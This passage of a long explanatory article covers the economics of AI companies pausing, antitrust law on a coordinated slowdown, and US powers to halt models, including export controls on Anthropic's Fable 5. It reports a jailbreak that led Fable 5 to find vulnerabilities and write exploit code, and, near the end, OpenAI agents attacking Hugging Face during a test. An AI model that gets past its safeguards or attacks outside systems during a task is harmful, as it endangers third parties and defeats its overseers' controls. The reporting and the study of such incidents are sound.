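In the middle range, the decision depends on how likely the other company is to pause. If that chance is p, pausing earns 3p on average and continuing earns 2 − L + 2p, so pausing is better when p is greater than 2 − L. With L at 1.2, a company should pause only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. With L at 1.8, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Leaders who sincerely believe in the danger may therefore continue because they doubt that their rival will pause. Anthropic's policy fits this range well, since the company also promises to match its competitors'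 precautions, delaying its own models if necessary, once it has strong evidence that all of them can contain the risk.

Much of the dispute between Sacks and the companies is therefore about the size of L. Sacks thinks it is large, and customers who leave an unreliable supplier would add to it. But a victim who cannot trace an attack to a particular model collects nothing, and a court cannot collect more than a company owns. Liability can therefore make a company careful about ordinary harm but leave it far too lax about extreme harm. In the disaster that Coxon and Hubinger fear most, L would include no legal liability, because nobody would be left to sue.

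### What formal models add

In the table, harm falls only on the company that continues. Economists have built models in which a disaster hits every company, including one that has paused.

In an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), developers can finish sooner by skimping on safety. They skimp more when they know more about a rival's progress, according to the summary in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

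Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to improve, anywhere from not at all to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. While the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. This risk does not fall as the gap between capability and safety knowledge widens. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

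The result has the same three ranges as the worked example, but they depend on the danger of a shared disaster instead of L. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, both racing and mutual restraint are stable. When it is high, restraint is stable but all-out racing is not, because a leading firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The boundaries depend on three numbers: α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it; and g, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, they are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Unlike in the table, at low danger these firms would rather race than hold back together, so no agreement between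 them would help.

Fudenberg and Koh worked through a case with the danger at 0.9, near the top of the middle range. A firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the beginning, a loss of about 1.5 per cent. A firm that cares only about profit would not accept that loss, but one whose leaders feared a catastrophe could easily afford it. The case is illustrative, so the figure can't be applied to Anthropic's finances. But it does show that pausing alone can reduce a firm's profit without ruining it, and the companies' argument depends on pausing alone being close to ruinous.

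Fudenberg and Koh also considered secrecy. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can break a mutual slowdown and build a lead before its rival notices. The longer the rival takes to notice, the more tempting this becomes, and in the middle range of danger a long enough delay makes restraint impossible. An embedded evaluator who reported internal progress would shorten that delay. The 2016 model conflicts with this, probably because its developers make one decision and cannot respond to what they learn later, so news of a close rival only tempts them to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other, monitoring deters cheating. AI companies behave more like firms that can respond, which favours Amodei's plan to put testers inside them.

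*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint would improve safety. The model has three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety work and research on more capable models. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and developing more capable AI early improves a company's odds of winning the market. When all three race, they put half their computing power into capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

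If only one company adopts that slow pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50 per cent to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of the danger remains, and the company that slows down gives up its chance of leading the market.

Gan traces the problem mainly to the contest for that prize. Under a rule that applied to all of them, the companies would accept another month's delay if it cut the accumulated danger by 0.25 percentage points. A company in a race would require a cut of 8.3 points. Of that, 0.25 comes from its impatience, 0.5 from counting only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and the remaining 7.5 from the fear of losing to a rival.

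These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed how hard the companies race and set the strength of competition to match. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller absolute reduction. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so it cannot be used to test Sacks's claim that customers reward caution.

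*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had players compete in a race instead of calculating the best strategy. In each round, a company advances by 1 if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it does not, and it always gains more in that round by developing unsafely. But every unsafe choice raises the risk that the company loses everything when the game ends, which happens after nine rounds on average. This resembles liability in practice, since the gains arrive each quarter and the lawsuit comes years later. According to the paper's full title, the AI models that played the game followed extreme policies, while humans were more varied. That variety is a reason for caution about any theoretical model in which every company makes the same calculation.

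### Who counts as a rival

In Gan's model, catastrophe becomes more likely as more companies join the race. With two companies, each puts 11 per cent of its computing power into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, those figures are 50 and 75 per cent, and with four, 95 and 81 per cent. If one of two companies cuts back slightly, the other does too, but with three companies this depends on how large the prize is. So if Sacks is right about the duopoly, his advice is much more realistic.

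Not everyone agrees with Sacks that the leaders' rivals would find it hard to catch up. The investor Michael Burry shared his suspicion of the companies' motives but wrote that "competition is coming up fast", according to Asianet Newsable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote about what might limit Meta "as we get closer to the frontier", which implies that it had not reached the frontier but intended to. The Tribune quoted his post in *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. Alberto agreed with Sacks. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. If so, a company considering a pause cannot know how many months it has before a third competitor catches up.

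Even in a perfect duopoly, each company has one rival. Sacks partly acknowledged this in the post that Townhall reproduced, where he wrote that a pact between the two companies would be the simplest way to keep superintelligence from being built. But under a pact neither company would be stopping alone, and in the same post Sacks accused them of wanting to form a cartel.

### China

Competition from Chinese developers is the hardest problem for anyone who recommends that one company stop alone. In June, Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counted, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Alberto, writing in September, thought China was so far behind that the West could slow down without losing its lead. Neither gave a method for measuring the gap.

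If Sacks's figure is right, American companies that stopped training new models while Chinese companies carried on would lose their lead in roughly six to nine months. If they halved their speed instead, the lead would last roughly 12 to 18 months. Both estimates assume that the two countries' developers would otherwise advance at the same speed. Amodei hoped that slowing down might give alignment research an extra year or two. At half speed, gaining one extra year would take two years, by which time China would be ahead.

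The arithmetic is too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on American ones. Some may train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and they would slow down too if American developers did. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to widen the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing model theft and unauthorised distillation. He wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice that lead. He was less sure when asked whether the United States should slow down if China would not, calling it "the toughest dilemma", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

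Liability makes this problem worse, because American courts have little power over a laboratory in Beijing. In the worked example, suppose the American company faces an L of 2.5 and its Chinese rival an L of 0.5. The American company pauses because it would lose money by continuing, while the Chinese company continues and earns 3.5. The liability that makes Sacks's advice work within the United States would then give the market to a Chinese company, the kind of competitor he worries about most.

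Sacks's statements are hard to reconcile. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead, but he also told CBS News that if America were to "pause all development", China would race ahead. If those two companies are the frontier, a pause by both would use up most of the American lead. If other American companies are close enough to preserve that lead, they could also overtake whichever company pauses. Sacks's post did say that China "has to be taken into account", and he could reply that he meant a modest slowdown rather than a halt, but that is roughly what Amodei had asked for.

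Some theorists think rival governments are freer to pause than this suggests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty of the technology. The leading state may feel secure enough to pause, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners. Earlier work cited in the paper describes the contest as a trust dilemma, which corresponds to the middle range of the worked example. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two equal players who learn about safety at the same rate, so its model cannot show how much of the American lead a pause would give up.

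China has shown little sign of the necessary trust. According to Alberto, the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Fitzpatrick thought China should want international guardrails because rogue agents threaten it too. But he thought the outcome would be obvious if American companies adopted guardrails and Chinese companies did not.

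The harm from falling behind also depends on how much a lead matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that the country that built an AI powerful enough to outweigh these factors would still control it.

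## Would competition law let the companies slow down together?

Kratsios gave his advice two days after four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A company acting alone may legally make less of its product, improve it more slowly or delay a launch, whatever its reasons. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, becomes a problem when competitors make that decision together.

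### What section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law of 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

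An agreement does not have to be written or secret, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do. But similar behaviour alone is not enough, because a company that copies a rival may be reacting to the market. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest a real agreement. To help show one, plaintiffs can point to private talks between the companies, or to conduct that would make no business sense unless each company expected the others to join in.

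This makes the companies' economic argument awkward in court. They say that stopping alone would be close to ruinous, so if several slow down at about the same time, a plaintiff can ask why each took that risk without an assurance from the others. Sacks's claim that caution is good business would be a better defence.

The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts use two tests for whether an agreement is unreasonable. They condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including price fixing, bid rigging and "naked" limits on output, meaning limits whose only purpose is to reduce competition. Good motives do not help the defendants in these cases. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid them more. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits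 to competition against the harm, and the choice of test often decides the case.

Specialists disagree about which legal test a slowdown would face. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He would defend them as ancillary restraints, which are limits that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies weakened their position by talking about a slowdown at all, when they could have proposed writing safety protocols together, with later releases as a side effect. The law firm Holland & Knight also thinks the form of the deal matters, and that a court would view a promise to slow down collectively much less favorably than joint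 safety research by companies that each keep their own timetable.

According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers it lawful for companies to test safety jointly and share threat information, but thinks the rule of reason is a fragile defense for a pact to slow innovation. The table applies these views to the kinds of cooperation that AI companies have discussed.

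| What competitors do together | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks, software flaws and incidents | Rule of reason, with little risk if they share only technical details |
| Test models or pay for safety research | Rule of reason, with modest risk if each company sets its own release dates |
| Require models to meet a common safety standard before release | Probably rule of reason, but riskier if the standard delays products or shuts out smaller firms |
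| Limit computing power for training, or the speed of improvement | High risk, and a court might condemn it outright |

An agreement of the last kind might be illegal even under the rule of reason. The closest precedent is probably *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Holland & Knight also cites. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against each other on price, because the society said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court accepted that competition might sometimes produce inferior work, but ruled that an industry cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. AI companies could reply that they would still compete on price and quality, and would limit only progress that nobody can yet make safe. No court has ruled on that argument for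 frontier models.

### The waiver request

Amodei raised the legal problem in his September essay, before anyone sued him. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

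The request was only for permission to talk, but Amodei's plan also called for companies to agree on limits. Holland & Knight says these could cover computing power, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Permission to talk would not necessarily protect any agreement the companies reached.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that Altman wrote on 14 September that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but could start work without waiting for "an antitrust exemption or legislation". The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping one another with safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

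Sacks rejected the request. In his view, companies could make their own products safe without any law being suspended, and the waiver was a pretext for a cartel. He told an interviewer on 14 September that safety was a company's basic duty and that the companies should not offer it in exchange for an antitrust exemption. They seemed to him to be bargaining with the government, 凤凰网 reported.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was also suspicious. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that the leading companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared this worry.

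The American Conservative compared the request to the National Recovery Administration, through which the government let industries organise themselves during the Great Depression. The comparison is a warning about what an exemption can become, but that programme covered much of the economy and affected prices and wages, while Amodei had asked for permission to talk about safety in one industry.

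Officials from the previous administration did not support a waiver either. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, told The Verge that companies need no exemption for real safety work "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the request a ruse.

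Kanter is probably right about shared tests and warnings, but his answer does not help companies that want to agree to limit how fast they develop AI. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The four subscribers filed their case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, on 18 September in federal court in the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying US subscribers to those services. Meta is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had responded to Amodei's call without endorsing it.

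The subscribers accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable. They ask for a jury trial, an order against the alleged agreement and treble damages (three times what subscribers lost). As an invented example, if slower progress made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less, ten million people who paid for a year would have lost $120 million, and the damages would be $360 million. Any one of the companies might have to pay the full amount.

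*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive posts as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement could help show why the companies would have wanted an agreement.

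The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. But a careful company might ask for legal clarity because it does not want to break the law. If courts treated such requests as evidence of guilt, fewer companies would make them.

The plaintiffs' complaint, as CBS News quotes it, is that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake. They also do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit*) or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust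 laws*, 2026).

The case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Musk agreed with an essay, which is different from promising to do what it recommends, and Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators does not limit how fast OpenAI improves its models. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may be more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact. If the case goes far enough, they may be able to obtain records of what the companies discussed. They would also have to show that subscribers received worse models than they otherwise would have, which is difficult because nobody knows how good those models would have been.

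The rulings reported so far are about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate its part (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

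### Lawful routes short of a waiver

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review before they carry it out. The department replies with a letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Evan Miller of Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like these leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

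On 17 September Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". Perfil reported that none had yet asked for one. Woodward was considering an update to a 2014 policy statement, in which the department and the FTC had said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law. An AI version could cover dangerous model behaviour as well as malicious software. Extending it to release dates or the pace of research would be harder, because companies normally compete on both.

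The companies had some reason to want clearer rules. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements they would normally not challenge. The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 but had not published one by July, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Ferguson had complained that the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark".

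A favourable letter or policy statement from an agency would not have stopped the Buist plaintiffs from suing. In such a document, the agency tells companies what it intends to do. A court may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments can still bring cases. According to Mondaq, an agency cannot create a new exemption from the statute, so Congress would have to authorise any waiver that blocked private lawsuits. The September accord, which the companies signed at the White House, gave them no immunity either, according to Legal 500.

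The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government in time face only actual damages instead of triple damages. The act also covers organisations that develop technical standards, but not automatically their member companies. A joint laboratory for alignment research could fit the act well, but a slowdown would fit badly because the act generally excludes agreements that restrict what partners may research outside the venture. Holland & Knight therefore describes the act's protection as partial.

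An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, except those that benefit consumers enough and meet other conditions. Until 2004 a company could ask the European Commission to approve an agreement in advance. Now the company must judge for itself whether the agreement qualifies, and defend that judgement if challenged. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the only soft safe harbour the Commission has since written for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this does not bind national courts.

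The European Commission has also fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion for jointly limiting technical progress. According to Clubic, they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies would have the opposite aim, because they would hold back their systems' power for the sake of safety. But a common safety standard could create the same legal problem if the companies also agreed not to exceed it.

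### What this means for Kratsios's advice

A company that believes its model is unsafe can follow Kratsios's advice without consulting a competition lawyer. Several companies can even pause at the same time, provided that each decides alone. They take a much greater legal risk if they promise one another to stop, and Kratsios offered them no protection for doing so. Pausing alone is therefore the safest option legally, but it is also the one most likely to lose a company business.

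The companies can still lobby together. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask for a law, even one that would restrict competition, and the Buist plaintiffs do not object to such requests. If Congress then required every frontier company to slow down, obeying the law would not be an agreement between them. By 30 November Amodei was asking for such limits, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

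A court order could have a similar effect. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that on 12 November the advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a California state court to stop five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, from developing or releasing anything more capable than their best current models. Those three companies are also defending themselves in another court against the charge that they agreed to slow down.

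## What powers did the government already have to stop a model?

Besides calling on companies to pause on their own, Kratsios claimed that the government had enough tools and had used them. He did not name the developer in his example, but SBS identified the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is a fairly safe inference, because the details match what happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

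### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that could help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

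At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Export law treats giving a foreign person access to controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

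Lutnick's letter had not told Anthropic to withdraw the models from American customers. Americans lost access because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. If Anthropic had already verified every user's nationality, it could have obeyed the letter and kept selling Fable 5 to Americans. Export controls are therefore a strange tool for making a product safe, since they restrict who may have it without changing the product.

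The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which appeared before the letter became public. The Commerce Department can use an "is-informed" letter to tell a company privately that some activity now needs a licence. It has regularly sent such letters to American chip firms about particular Chinese customers. Just Security associated this power with weapons of mass destruction, but Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Either way, the tool usually blocks sales to particular buyers, and officials applied it to every foreigner, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented.

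The department can also act quickly and with few checks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on challenging federal agencies in court. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional or exceeded the statute, but its model would probably stay offline in the meantime.

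### Was the danger real?

Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't deny attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models and the task, so outsiders with the report could check the claim.

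Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Kessler denied that the decision came from a phone call and told the House committee that it rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre. But Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department could have found the safeguards strong and still considered this gap too dangerous, but it did not argue this publicly in June.

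In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it would comply but objected to the government's standard. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a process for it that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

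The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attack still takes and how easily others could discover the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A technique that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking skills would score high on the first two.

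### The terms of the models' return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, announcing that foreign users no longer needed a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

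In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The second condition could cover almost anything, so Lutnick kept broad power to restrict the models again. The agreement also gave him some influence over future models.

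Kratsios's summary of the episode is roughly right, but he called the government's evidence credible without mentioning that Anthropic, the developer, disputed its importance. He also didn't mention that Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, or that the government acted only after the model had been on sale for three days.

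In August, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration what standards it used to judge a model a security risk, which agencies decided and under what legal authority, and what recourse a company had. They called its approach "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). The senators feared that customers would move to Chinese models if American ones could disappear overnight. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that price mattered more to those customers, though he agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse.

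The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. A published standard would have made that charge easier to refute.

### Voluntary testing before release

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to let officials examine powerful models before the public could use them. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process in three steps:

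1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting several officials, including Kratsios.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
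3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can protect important computer systems before attackers have the same capabilities.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. Lutnick was still able to demand an export licence soon afterwards, because the order does not change the powers agencies already have under other laws.

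Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they would not reveal what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the framework on 10 September.

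There are decent reasons to keep the hacking test secret, because a published threshold might help a company train a model to score just below it. It is less clear why the public should not know what happens when a model fails. The order itself does not require a developer to delay or cancel a release, even if government testers find something alarming.

When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. A company that declines the voluntary test therefore risks an export control letter. That risk gives the framework more force than its text alone does, but only if officials are willing to repeat what they did in June.

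Developers can also voluntarily let the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate their models. In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre can tell the developer or another agency about problems it finds, but the agreements do not make it a regulator.

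### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can sue companies in most of the economy for unfair or deceptive practices. In October it sent subpoenas (compulsory demands for information) to OpenAI and Anthropic, an FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News (*OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The commission also planned to question the companies' top executives, an unnamed source told Axios, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

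The FTC can subpoena records of training and internal tests that customers never see, but a subpoena does not stop a company from doing anything. To go further, the FTC must show that the company has broken the law or is about to. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

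The phrase "likely to cause" means the commission can act before anyone is hurt. It can also ask a federal judge for an injunction to stop a company that is about to break the law. These powers are the best support for the claim by Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that the FTC can block releases. But a judge would have to agree, and the commission would need persuasive evidence about a model that the public had not yet used. Blocking a release this way would be much slower than sending a letter from the Commerce Department.

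The FTC's earlier AI cases involved products already in use. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from pictures that users had not properly agreed to share. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years because the company's system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. Both companies settled. The orders show that the FTC can make a company delete a trained model or stop using one, but only after finding that consumers were wronged. Consumer law is hard to apply to an agent that attacks another company from inside a laboratory, because the agent has no customers yet.

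Companies' public promises can also give the FTC more to enforce. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the commission could act against signatories of the September accord who break their promises. But the accord came after Kratsios's interview, and the institute complains that the accord does not settle when the government may intervene or with what tools.

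### Criminal law and lawsuits by victims

After lunch with technology executives on 29 September, Trump told reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. In his June order, he had already told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order lists the federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully.

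Those laws work well against a criminal who tells an agent to rob a bank, but poorly against a developer whose agents misbehave, because the main computer crime law generally requires that somebody knowingly or intentionally broke into a system. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Prosecutors might have an easier case against a company that saw such an attack and let it continue than against one whose badly designed test caused an attack by accident. Even a successful prosecution would come only after the attack had happened.

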